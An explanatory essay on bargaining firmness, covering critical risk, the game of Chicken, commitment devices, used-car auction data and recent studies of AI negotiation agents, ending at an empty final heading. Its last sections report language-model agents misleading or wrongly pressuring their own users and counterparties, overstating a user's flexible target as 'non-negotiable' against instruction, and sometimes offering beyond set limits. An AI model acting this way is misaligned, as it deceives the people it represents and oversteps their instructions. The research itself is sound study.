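# Bargaining firmness in commercial deals and in crises, and how firm AI delegates should be

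## Firmness and the cost of failing to agree

Bargaining firmness is how far a negotiator holds to a demand instead of conceding, at the risk that the two sides reach no agreement. A car buyer who names a price and refuses to raise it is firm, and so is a government that will not withdraw its troops. Economists worked out the basic theory between about 1930 and 1960, at first for prices and wages and later for threats between nuclear powers. Most of the theory relies on one fraction and one game with four outcomes, and the mathematics involves only multiplication and rearranging simple equations.

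A negotiator often acts for someone else. The person, company or state being represented is the principal, and the person or AI system that negotiates for it is the delegate. Lawyers, union officials and ambassadors have long acted as delegates. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected machines to act as delegates too, often for particular humans. One of their examples was a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic and has to get other cars to make room, on behalf of the person inside.

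A principal who cannot sit in on every conversation has to decide beforehand how firm the delegate should be, and when. That decision gives the delegate a firmness profile, a rule or tendency that sets how firm a negotiator is in each kind of situation. Most people have one, though few have written it down. For example, the same person may haggle hard at a flea market and not at all with a surgeon.

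Firmness matters because negotiations can break down. Breakdown means that a negotiation ends without agreement, whatever the consequences, and these vary widely. When haggling fails in a bazaar, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the rug. When an athlete and a club cannot agree on a salary, the athlete usually goes to another club. When two states cannot agree, the result can be a war. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats all of these as bargaining but distinguishes ordinary haggling, in which both sides look for a deal that leaves them better off than the status quo, from strikes, boycotts, price wars and extortion, which work through threats of damage, sometimes to both sides.

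The cost of breakdown is what a party loses if the parties fail to agree. In most commerce this loss is bounded, meaning that it has a known limit and the party can absorb it. A seller, for example, might lose a single sale. In a military standoff there may be no known limit, and the loss may be more than either side can survive.

### Two meanings of "stakes"

People often say that a negotiator should be tougher, or more careful, when the stakes are high. "Stakes" can mean the prize, which is what a party gains by getting its own terms instead of the other side's, or what it loses if talks break down. A bigger prize makes holding out more worthwhile, while a bigger loss from breakdown makes it less so. Holding out may be sensible when two companies negotiate a supply contract worth millions that either could replace next week. If two nuclear powers are quarrelling over an uninhabited rock,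 the stakes are also high, but it may be more sensible to concede.

Put numbers on it. Suppose the other side has made an offer and the negotiator must either take it or hold firm. Let W be the value of getting one's own terms, A the value of accepting the other side's, and D the value of breakdown, with W the largest and D the smallest. Accepting yields A for certain. Holding firm is a gamble: if p is the probability that it ends in breakdown, it is worth (1 − p)W + pD on average. Holding firm is the better choice as long as

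(1 − p)W + pD > A

which rearranges to

p < (W − A) / (W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the probability of breakdown below which holding firm is worth more than accepting the other side's terms. The numerator, W − A, is what a party gains if holding firm succeeds. The denominator is that gain plus A − D, which is what the party loses if talks break down when it could have had A.

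Suppose W = 1,000 and A = 400. If both sides leave with nothing when talks break down, D = 0 and the critical risk is 600/1,000, or 60%. The negotiator can be right to hold out even when breakdown is more likely than not. If W and A stay the same but breakdown costs a million, D = −1,000,000 and the critical risk falls to 600/1,001,000, or about 0.06%. A negotiator who is 99.9% sure that the other side will fold should now concede, because the remaining 0.1% chance of breakdown exceeds the critical risk. Holding out would be justified at 99.95%, but hardly anyone can tell those two levels of confidence apart in the middle of an argument, so in practice the second negotiator has almost no room to be firm.

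A larger prize can raise the critical risk again, but it has to be much larger. With D at −1,000,000 and A still at 400, the critical risk returns to 60% only when W reaches 1,501,000. If every value in the first example is a thousand times larger (W = 1,000,000, A = 400,000, D = 0), the critical risk is also 60%. Large sums alone don't justify either firmness or caution, because the critical risk depends on the ratio of the prize to the cost of breakdown.

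### From wage bargaining to nuclear threats

The weak point of the formula is p, the chance of breakdown, because it depends on whether the other side concedes, and the other side is making the same calculation. Schelling (1956) describes this circularity in *An Essay on Bargaining*. One party concedes because it thinks the other will not, and the other holds out because it thinks the first will concede. Within the range of deals that both prefer to no deal, either party would retreat from any given point if it had to, and each knows this about the other.

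Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, had proposed a solution in 1930. Each side works out its critical risk, and the side with the lower one makes the next concession. Suppose a supplier and a retailer have to divide a profit of 1,000 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The supplier demands 800, leaving the retailer 200, while the retailer demands 600, leaving the supplier 400. The supplier's critical risk is (800 − 400)/800, or 50%, and the retailer's is (600 − 200)/600, or 67%. The supplier can tolerate less risk, so it makes a concession, and then both recalculate.

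Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, compared this procedure with John Nash's newer theory, whose solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over breakdown. Bishop (1964) recounts in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* that Harsanyi translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and found that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's. In the example, the supplier's proposal has a product of 800 × 200 = 160,000 and the retailer's has 400 × 600 = 240,000. Simple algebra shows that the side with the lower critical risk is always the one whose proposal has the lower product, so each concession moves toward a higher product. The process stops at 500 each, where the product reaches its maximum of 250,000.

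If the supplier's stock is perishable, breakdown might cost the supplier 500 while the retailer still loses nothing. The supplier's critical risk in the opening position then drops from 50% to 400/1,300, about 31%, and the settlement moves to 250 for the supplier and 750 for the retailer. If the retailer would also lose 500, the split returns to 500 each. Equal losses from breakdown make both parties more cautious without changing the division, which shifts only when one party would lose more and is therefore in a weaker position.

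All of this assumes that the two sides agree about what they would lose if talks broke down. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, relaxed that assumption and found that the theory's conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small differences in how the bargainers perceive those losses, depending on whether their beliefs are optimistic in a sense he defines. This seriously limits the theory's use in crises, because two governments may have very different ideas of what a war would be like, whereas two companies can look up the price of a lost order.

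Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, applied this kind of calculation to threats. In a March 1959 lecture, which RAND published as Ellsberg (1968), *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, he set up a game between a threatener and a victim. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. In the notation used above, W is resisting without punishment, A is complying, and D is resisting and being punished. The threatener need only convince the victim that the probability of punishment exceeds the victim's critical risk, which can be small if the punishment is terrible enough. But punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which gives every such threat what Ellsberg called a built-in implausibility. Ellsberg (1960), *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used expected values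 in the same way to analyze the choice between launching an all-out nuclear strike and waiting. The two options are equally good at some threshold probability of enemy attack.

So a high cost of breakdown gives a negotiator a reason to concede, but also a reason to hold out, because the opponent faces the same cost and will give way to a fairly small risk of breakdown.

### Chicken

The standard model of this bind is Chicken. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each side does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if both hold firm. One simple version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

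| | Other side yields | Other side holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −V, +V |
| **Hold firm** | +V, −V | −L, −L |

L is the damage from breakdown. It is larger than V, so a crash is worse than a defeat. The prize, as defined above, is the difference between winning and losing, which is 2V, so a larger prize means a larger V.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one side holds firm and the other yields. The side that holds firm can't do better, and the side that yields could only exchange a loss of V for a loss of L. Neither equilibrium ends in a crash, which makes it hard to use them to explain why crises are dangerous. Slantchev (2014), in a set of university lectures titled *National Security Strategy*, notes that war never occurs in either of these equilibria in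 a similar crisis game, because one of the players submits. He then turns to the third equilibrium, in which both sides leave something to chance.

In a mixed equilibrium each side holds firm with some probability and yields otherwise. Let q be the probability that the other side is firm. Holding firm then yields (1 − q)V − qL on average, and yielding gives −qV, because the yielding side gets 0 if the other yields too and loses V if it does not. A side is willing to mix only when the two are equal:

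(1 − q)V − qL = −qV

The terms in qV cancel and leave V = qL, so q = V/L. By symmetry, each side is firm with probability V/L. They choose independently, so both are firm with probability V²/L². Each side's expected crash loss is that probability times the damage L, or V²/L.

The threshold V/L is lower than the one the critical-risk formula gives. With W = V, A = −V and D = −L, the formula gives 2V/(V + L). For V = 10 and L = 20, that is 67%, compared with 50% in the game. The thresholds differ because the formula assumes that a party that gives way always gets the other side's terms, while in Chicken the other side may give way at the same moment. That possibility makes yielding a better option and firmness harder to justify.

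Four cases show what happens when costs rise:

| V | L | How often each side is firm | Chance that both are firm | Expected crash loss per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% (equilibrium) | 25% | 5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% (equilibrium) | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50% (no adjustment) | 25% | 250 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% (equilibrium) | 25% | 250 |

From the first row to the second, a crash becomes fifty times as damaging, but the expected loss falls by a factor of fifty because both sides become much less firm. The third row has the same payoffs as the second, but both sides keep the level of firmness that suited L = 20. Their expected crash loss is 250, or 2,500 times the equilibrium figure. These results support the idea that a negotiator, human or AI, ought to become less firm as failure becomes more damaging.

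The fourth row shows why that idea should not be stated too loosely. Here the prize has grown in step with the damage, so V/L is again one half and equilibrium firmness has not fallen. The expected loss is the same 250, but this time neither side has made a mistake by the standards of the game. Real crises may well be like this, since the issues over which states risk war are seldom trivial to them. A government that believes its survival is at issue has both a large V and a large L. If "stakes" means both quantities together, higher stakes do not imply less firmness, and two perfectly calculating opponents can still expect enormous losses.

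The results also depend on which side fails to adjust. With V = 10 and L = 1,000 as before, suppose one side still holds firm half the time while the other holds firm at the equilibrium rate of 1%. The rigid side's average result is −0.1, exactly what it would get by adjusting, while the flexible side's falls from −0.1 to −9.9. If the flexible side then notices the pattern and always yields, it cuts its average loss to 5, and the rigid side gains an average of 5. Commitment is therefore an advantage only when the other side adjusts to it, and rigidity on both sides is ruinous.

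### Why it can pay to tie one's own hands

A commitment is a step that leaves a party worse off if it concedes later, or makes conceding impossible. In Chicken, a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop has made a commitment, provided that the other driver sees it. The other driver must then choose between losing V and losing L, so he yields. Schelling borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident. In his account, commitment leaves that chance with the opponent, who must then use it.

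In his main, tamer example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, who knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 better off than not buying, but now it would leave him $4,000 worse off. In the critical-risk formula, W is 4,000 and D is 0. Before the bet, A is 1,000 and the critical risk is 75%. After it, A is −4,000 and the formula yields 200%, so no probability of breakdown would make him raise his offer. The bet has made him completely firm because conceding is now worse for him than failing to agree, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

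Schelling also saw weaknesses in this tactic. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A commitment that the opponent cannot see gives up flexibility needlessly. And most commitments outside textbooks are matters of degree, so neither party quite knows how strong they are.

Appointing a delegate is one of the most common ways to commit. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent can truthfully say that a higher price is impossible. An agent may also have its own reasons to be firm. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it represents because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Similarly, union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks want management to see that the leaders would lose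 their positions if they settled for less. Dafoe and colleagues list delegation, along with reputation, contracts and hardware, among the commitment devices that research on cooperative AI should study.

Ellsberg counted four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, as the house buyer does, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last was Hitler, whose irrationality was real. In a companion lecture on credible commitments, Slantchev (2014) lists three ways: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Manipulating risk includes brinkmanship, which is deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that is not fully under control, to make the other side yield. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models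 brinkmanship as a dynamic game of Chicken.

Both sides can use all of these methods, at least in principle. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the parties bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by letter, and the oath binds from the moment of signature, the buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter, swearing to accept no less than $19,000, is already in the post. Each is then bound to a price the other can no longer accept, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred almost any price in between.

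Signing such a letter is a game of Chicken. If V is 10 and L is 1,000, signing is worthwhile only when the chance that the other side has already signed is below 1%. But if a party is confident of being first, a large L makes signing more attractive, because it gives the opponent a strong reason to give in. A large loss from breakdown therefore discourages firmness in a party that expects the other side to be firm, but encourages early commitment in a party that expects to commit first. If both parties expect to be first, both will sign and the negotiation will break down.

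A party can retreat from some commitments. If it has staked its name on a demand, it needs an excuse to back down, and Schelling observed that the opponent can often supply one by showing that a moderate concession is consistent with what the party said before. For this to work, the opponent must not claim too much of a victory. An excuse doesn't help when retreat is impossible, as it is for the driver who cannot stop.

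### What the equilibrium does not establish

The mixed equilibrium is a consistency condition, not a prediction that people become less firm as danger grows. It is the one level of firmness that, if both sides had it, would give neither a reason to change. This leaves open how they would find that level, and the incentive to stay there is weak, because at equilibrium each side does equally well by holding firm, yielding or mixing in any proportion. People in a crisis are also unlikely to choose at random. Harsanyi offered a better reading in 1973, in which each side may make a definite choice based on its own exact payoffs, and its behaviour looks random only because the opponent does not know them.

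In the equation for q, each side's firmness depends on the other side's payoffs. If only the first side's damage from breakdown rises from 20 to 1,000, with V at 10 for both, then in equilibrium the second side is firm only 1% of the time, while the first is still firm half the time. The side with far more to lose is therefore firmer, contrary to both Zeuthen's rule and common sense. In the mixed equilibrium, firmness falls as breakdown becomes more damaging because the game assumes that both sides suffer equally from it. For a single negotiator whose own losses have grown, critical risk is the better guide.

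The simple game also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and choose once, at the same time. Crises are rarely like that. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (mutually assured destruction), Powell (1987) modeled two states that move in turn and lack full information about each other. He wanted firmer foundations for the notions of critical risk and resolve (roughly, a state's willingness to run risks). His results conflicted in several places with the looser models then in use, and he questioned the popular conclusion that the state with greater resolve will prevail.

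This analysis assumes that negotiators calculate. Schelling defended the assumption as productive for building theory, but acknowledged that the results might be a good approximation of actual behaviour or a caricature, and that theorists would have to judge that separately. Real negotiators get angry, misread each other, and carry habits from one setting into the next. A pair could hold firm half the time even when a crash means a loss of 1,000, although that is bad play by the standards of the game.

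## Used-car dealers, for whom failure costs one sale

About 15 million used cars pass through American wholesale auctions every year. Dealers buy stock there from other dealers, banks, rental companies and manufacturers, and around 40% of attempts to sell a car fail. The traders are professionals and no single car matters much to them, so these auctions show how people bargain when they lose little by failing to agree. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) uses auction records to estimate how often a buyer and a seller walk away from a deal that would have left both better off, a rate that is usually hidden.

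### Bargaining by telephone

The seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price. An auctioneer then raises the price until only one bidder remains, which takes a minute or so. That bidder gets the car if his bid exceeds the reserve. Otherwise he can leave or bargain, with his bid as the first offer. If he bargains, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept, quit or make a counteroffer. If she makes one, the auction house phones the buyer, who has the same choices. The calls continue, typically two or three hours apart, until somebody accepts or quits, a process economists call alternating-offer bargaining.

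The buyer never sees the reserve, and the seller can go below it without penalty, so it is not a commitment in the sense of the previous section. Sellers often do go below it. Among cars offered by dealers, the average reserve was $7,405 and the average high bid was only $6,253, yet about 70% of the cars sold.

Larsen's data come from six auction houses and cover January 2007 to March 2010. After he removed incomplete and unusual records, 264,966 attempted sales remained, about half of them by dealers. The data include offers made by phone and talks that failed, whereas most bargaining data contain only the final prices of completed deals. NBER, an American economic research organisation, has since released the data to other researchers.

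In the dealers' half of the data, about 119,000 attempts to sell a car went past the auction into bargaining. Larsen's counts imply that the seller accepted the high bid in 65% of them, quit in 19% and asked for more in 16%. Only about 23% of the talks in which the seller asked for more ended in a sale. The rate was low partly because these were harder cases, with bids further below the reserve on average, but asking for more clearly risked losing the sale. One pair bargained for ten rounds and settled $2,600 above the high bid.

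### How many good deals fail

A failed negotiation is not necessarily a mistake. If the seller would rather keep the car than take 8,000 and the buyer would pay at most 7,000, they should not trade. To identify which failures were mistakes, Larsen needed each side's private value, meaning the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take, but nobody records those values.

In a rising auction, a bidder drops out when the price passes what the car is worth to him, so the final price shows the second-highest value among the bidders. After adjusting for model, age, mileage and other differences between cars, Larsen could work out how buyers' values are distributed from many such prices and an estimate of how many people usually bid.

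For sellers he could only set limits. A seller who accepts an offer of p must value the car at p or less, and one who quits at p must value it at p or more. A seller who names a new price reveals neither. So for any offer p,

share who accept p ≤ share who value the car at p or less ≤ 1 − share who quit at p

The gap between the two limits is made up of cases where the seller made a counteroffer or the buyer left before she could answer. For example, when the high bid was $1,000 below what the car's characteristics predicted, the method showed that between 56% and 80% of sellers valued their cars at no more than the bid. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a theory of how people haggle. Larsen assumed only that sellers don't accept less than what the car is worth to them or walk away from more, and that sellers' values are unrelated to buyers' once the car itself is taken into account.

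By this method he estimated that 35.4% of negotiations over dealers' cars fail (the raw count is 31.6%). His estimates of the waste are ranges because the sellers' values are:

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large owners |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that fail although both sides could have gained | 17.2–22.5% | 19.9–23.5% |
| Share of all failures that these represent | 48.5–63.6% | 58.2–68.7% |
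| Average gain lost per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Share of the possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |

So at least about half of the failures were deals that both sides should have wanted.

Earlier versions of the study differ slightly. In the first working paper, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2014), Larsen used about 270,000 sequences and reported that bargaining achieved 80–91% of the gains possible given what each side could not know about the other. In the September 2019 revision, Larsen instead measured losses against all possible gains and estimated them at 12–23%, with 17–24% of pairs missing a worthwhile deal. The published article keeps the 2019 figures.

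Private information alone explains little of the waste in this market, since it would cause a loss of only $9–59 per dealer's car under the best possible procedure. Larsen doesn't settle whether the rest comes from the telephone procedure or from how people bargain within it, so his figures don't show what share of the failures firmness caused. They do show that people regularly hold out past the point where they could have made a deal, and a simple pricing problem shows why a sensible seller might do so.

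### The price of one final offer

Suppose a seller values a car at 8,000. She knows that the buyer's value lies somewhere between 8,000 and 12,000, with every value equally likely, and she can make one final offer. At a price P, the chance that the buyer accepts is (12,000 − P)/4,000, and a sale earns her P − 8,000. Her average gain is

(P − 8,000)(12,000 − P) / 4,000

which is highest at P = 10,000, halfway between the two points where it is zero. At that price half the sales fail, and she gains 1,000 on average. If she asked 9,000, three-quarters of the sales would succeed, but her average gain would be only 750.

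Each of those failures wastes a possible gain, because the buyer always values the car more than the seller does. The possible gains from trade average 2,000 per car, and the failures destroy 500 of that, or 25%, which is slightly above Larsen's range for dealers. The seller is not making a mistake, because the higher price on her other sales more than makes up for the lost ones, and the buyer bears part of the loss.

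Now suppose that each failure also costs her an extra amount C, perhaps because she has to store the car or has promised its space to another one. She pays C whenever the buyer refuses, which happens with probability (P − 8,000)/4,000, so her average gain becomes

(P − 8,000)(12,000 − C − P) / 4,000

The extra cost has the same effect on her decision as lowering the buyer's highest possible value by C. The best price is now 10,000 − C/2, and the share of sales that fail is 50% minus C/8,000.

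| Extra cost of failure, C | Best price | Sales that fail | Average gain at the best price | Average gain if she stays at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,500 | 37.5% | 562.50 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 9,000 | 25% | 250 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 0% | 0 | −1,000 |

The right amount of firmness falls steadily as failure becomes more expensive, reaching zero when failure costs an extra 4,000. A seller who sticks to 10,000 when failure costs an extra 1,000 gives up only 62.50 per car and could easily fail to notice. When the extra cost is 4,000, the same seller loses an average of 1,000, compared with an average gain of 1,000 when there is no extra cost.

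The last row depends on every buyer valuing the car at 8,000 or more, which real sellers can't count on. Larsen estimates that in 13–18% of the dealers' negotiations, no price would have suited both sides, so even a seller who asked for no profit would sometimes have failed to make a sale.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved that a seller who can commit to a price, and who meets risk-neutral buyers (those who care only about their average gain) one at a time, should quote each a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Haggling lets her charge eager buyers more, but it also teaches them to refuse high prices and wait, and she loses more from this than she gains. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2001), in *When to Haggle*, found that if the buyer dislikes risk, the seller may do better to make a first offer and, if he refuses, make a second only some of the time.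 The chance that no second offer will come pushes a cautious buyer to accept the first, as in a very mild version of brinkmanship where only a sale is at risk.

Larsen's simulations agree with the 1983 result. If dealers selling cars could each make one binding final offer, and chose it well, their average gain would rise from $1,171–3,088 to $1,870–4,349. Buyers would gain less, but the two sides' combined gain would rise, and sales would be about as frequent as now or more frequent. So firmness doesn't have to be wasteful if the seller picks the right price and the buyer believes it is final, but the auctions give the seller no way to convince the buyer of that. The 2019 revision also found that the secret reserves were mostly higher than the best binding price would have been, perhaps because a seller who can abandon her reserve by phone loses little by setting it too high.

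### Why dealers can afford it

A dealer who loses a sale still has the car. According to the 2014 paper, an unsold car usually stays at the auction house until the next suitable sale, often several weeks later, and the seller can set a new reserve. Cars in the full data went through the auction 1.67 times on average. Other buyers can make offers during the first negotiation or after it fails, and in about 3% of cases the auction house went on to bargain with the next interested buyer. The disappointed buyer can bid on a similar car. Even after a sale, a buyer who thinks he has bought a lemon can, under certain conditions, ask the auction house to cancel the deal or lower the price, which happens in fewer than 3% of sales.

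Larsen's figures already include these second chances. His measure of the seller's value includes what she expects from trying again, and he treats the buyer's value similarly, so the $422–1,139 is what the two sides lose after allowing for their other options. The loss is bounded. In terms of critical risk, D is only a little below A, so a negotiator can reasonably accept a high chance of breakdown.

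Dealers also average over many sales. In the example above, a seller who asks 10,000 for a car has an equal chance of gaining 2,000 or nothing. Over a hundred cars she can expect to gain about 100,000, with about a 95% chance that the total falls between 80,000 and 120,000. Asking 9,000 would gain her about 75,000. After a hundred cars the firm seller is almost certainly ahead, although she has lost around fifty sales. A company that uses an AI system to haggle over thousands of purchases could rely on the same averaging, but a government can't, because it can't repeat the same war many times.

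The waste is still considerable. Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, a short summary for general readers, notes that the cars typically sell for $6,000–10,000 and the auction house's fees are about $300 a car, so the average loss per negotiation is often larger than the fees. Across the 119,000 negotiations over dealers' cars, the losses total between $50 million and $136 million, which nobody receives. Each dealer can tolerate his share and may be right not to change anything, but the trade as a whole is poorer.

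### When a commercial loss is not bounded

People haggling over a price don't always get a second chance if talks fail. In a ransom negotiation, the captive has the most to lose from a breakdown and may have no part in the talks. Larsen compares his results with a study by Ambrus, Chaney and Salitsky (2018), which estimated that ransom negotiations with pirates lost 14% of the possible gains, a share within his range for used cars. If people automatically became less firm when failure would be worse, we might expect ransom talks to lose a much smaller share. The comparison shows no sign of this, but it is weak evidence because the two studies use different models and the share of lost gains doesn't directly measure firmness.

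A failed negotiation can also destroy one of the parties. Hostess Brands, the American maker of Twinkies, was already in bankruptcy in November 2012 when its bakers' union went on strike against cuts in pay and benefits. The company threatened to close for good unless the strikers returned. Too few did, and the company, which had employed about 18,500 people, went into liquidation. New owners bought the brands and resumed selling Twinkies the following year, but this did little to help most of the former workers.

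The breakdown was only one cause. The union blamed years of bad management, and a baker who expected the company to fail anyway had little reason to accept lower pay first. For him A was hardly better than D, which makes the critical risk very high, so holding firm could be reasonable even with his job at stake. Members of the Teamsters, the drivers' union, had voted to accept the cuts, but they lost their jobs too.

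Negotiators leave losses of that kind out of their own calculations. If each failed sale costs a third party 4,000, the seller in the earlier example, whose car is worth 8,000, still does best by asking 10,000. Half the sales still fail, so the third party loses an average of 2,000 each time she bargains, twice what she gains.

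## AI negotiators in commercial deals

Large companies already let software bargain for them. In 2022 Walmart used a platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can negotiate in ordinary language with people or with each other.

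When a delegate repeats a mistake over hundreds of sales, the losses add up rather than evening out as luck does. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bargaining, warns that automation can spread systematic errors across transactions along with the gains. In the pricing example above, a seller who ignored an extra failure cost of 1,000 gave up only 62.50 per car, but a system that repeated the mistake on 10,000 cars would give up 625,000. That loss is still bounded, but it is large enough to justify checking how firm these systems are.

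### When walking away is right

A high rate of agreement can be a fault, because a delegate should walk away when no price suits both sides. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores possible and impossible deals separately. In its test, TERMS-Bench, a language model negotiates with a simulated buyer or seller. A program chooses the simulated side's offers, acceptances and exits, and a second language model only puts those choices into words. The researchers set both sides' limits, so they know whether a deal was possible.

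Each of 13 models negotiated over a price 1,800 times. Only 1,200 of these negotiations had a price that both sides could accept, and the table gives results for those. If a seller will accept no less than 8,000 and a buyer will pay no more than 9,000, a price of 8,700 gives the seller 70% of the 1,000 gain.

| Negotiator | Deals reached when possible | Average share of the gain kept in each deal |
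|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.8% | 64% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini (an older, smaller model) | 52.2% | 36% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining room with each offer | 99.9% | 39% |
| Fixed rule: concede 1% of the remaining room with each offer | 92.2% | 30% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, every model reached at least 95% of the possible deals. Twelve models never agreed to an impossible deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 cases. The firmer of the two fixed rules in the table closed fewer deals and got less from each, so stubbornness alone can't explain the models' better results.

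Larsen's car dealers missed a worthwhile deal in 17–22% of their talks, far more often than most of these models. The comparison is loose because the simulated opponent walks out only if the latest offer is worse for it than no deal, whereas real dealers are less patient. But other experiments also suggest that language models are less firm than people. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) summarise one by Qian and colleagues. Models made cautious proposals that the other side usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In another experiment, by Kirshner and colleagues, models were more likely than people to reach a deal.

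Zhang and colleagues also found that each model had its own bargaining style. Some opened high and stayed there, some opened high and then gave way, and some accepted early. No model changed style when the type of opponent changed. Each model therefore had a firmness profile that nobody had deliberately given it. A model's style also did not predict whether it respected its own limit. When a deal was possible, GLM-5.1 held out strongly and Doubao compromised quickly. When no deal was possible, GLM-5.1 sometimes made offers beyond its limit, while Doubao kept to its limit.

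Throughout TERMS-Bench, failing to reach a deal was worth zero to both sides. The results therefore show a bargaining style that stays consistent across opponents, but they do not show whether it would stay the same if failure had worse consequences.

### Adding a user to the conversation

In TERMS-Bench the model works alone after getting its instructions. People who hire a negotiator often stay in touch, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what difference that contact makes. It cites *Project Deal*, a 2026 trial by Kevin Troy and colleagues, as a sign that people increasingly trust agents with important negotiations. The experiment by Pan, Lyu and colleagues used simulated users and no real money.

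The researchers ran eight models from four families (GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek) through seven games. Three games are sales of a "widget", a used Honda Civic and a bicycle. In the other four, the agents split $100, divide camping supplies, divide books, hats and balls, or negotiate a freelance engineer's hourly rate and contract length. The same model bargained for both sides. For each model and game, the researchers ran 100 negotiations without a user and 100 in which one side had a user, for a total of 11,200.

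Without a user, the agent read its principal's preferences at the start and could close a deal itself. When there was a user, the agent had to ask for those preferences, could consult the user privately during the talks, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The user was less involved in two further conditions. A passive user gave the agent the preferences and answered everything else with "I'll leave it to you", and an opening-only user gave guidance at the start and then became passive.

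Pan and colleagues measured firmness by the opening offer and by the average concession, which is the distance between an agent's first and last offers divided by the number of offers after the first. A seller who opens at 90 and comes down to 70 over four more offers has an average concession of 5. With a user present, concessions were significantly smaller in six of the seven games and larger in the seventh, the camping game. Across all seven, they were smaller by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), a modest but clear shift. Agents also made more offers, 5.0 on average compared with 2.9 without a user. Opening offers became more demanding on average, though not in every game.

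Firmer agents earned more for their users, but only if the users contributed something:

| Condition | Change in the user's payout | Talks in which the agent misled or wrongly pressed its user | Talks in which it misled or wrongly pressed the other side, or offered terms outside the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only user | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
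| Full user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The gain was largest in the widget sale, at 36%. It was not significant in the two games with several kinds of goods, where a good deal depends on finding out which goods the other side wants least. In the Honda sale it was only 1.4%, partly because the seller's payout is scored as the whole price, so an extra $500 on a $12,500 car counts as just 4%.

Some of the added firmness probably came from the users' instructions. In the transcripts that Pan and colleagues publish, simulated users tell their agents to open strongly and concede gradually. Human users, whom the researchers have not yet tested, might ask for something else.

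### A target that became "non-negotiable"

Agents also went beyond their instructions by presenting a user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed constraint, which Pan and colleagues call preference hardening. In one negotiation, the user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the agent not to make up a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Preference hardening appeared in 2.92% of negotiations without a user and 17.35% with one. The researchers identified these cases with an AI judge, which agreed closely with a human reader on a sample of 20 negotiations.

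Preference hardening resembles one of Schelling's commitments, but an agent that says "non-negotiable" can accept a lower offer on its next turn without penalty, and the other side has no way to check the claim. As one would expect, such talk had little effect. The typical correlation between hardening and payout was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This is a small fault in a sale. The principal may miss a deal he would have liked, or look inflexible to a supplier he will deal with again. Pan and colleagues don't count hardening as misaligned behaviour, because it can be a legitimate tactic, but a principal who had expressly forbidden it might disagree.

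### Did the firmer agents lose more deals?

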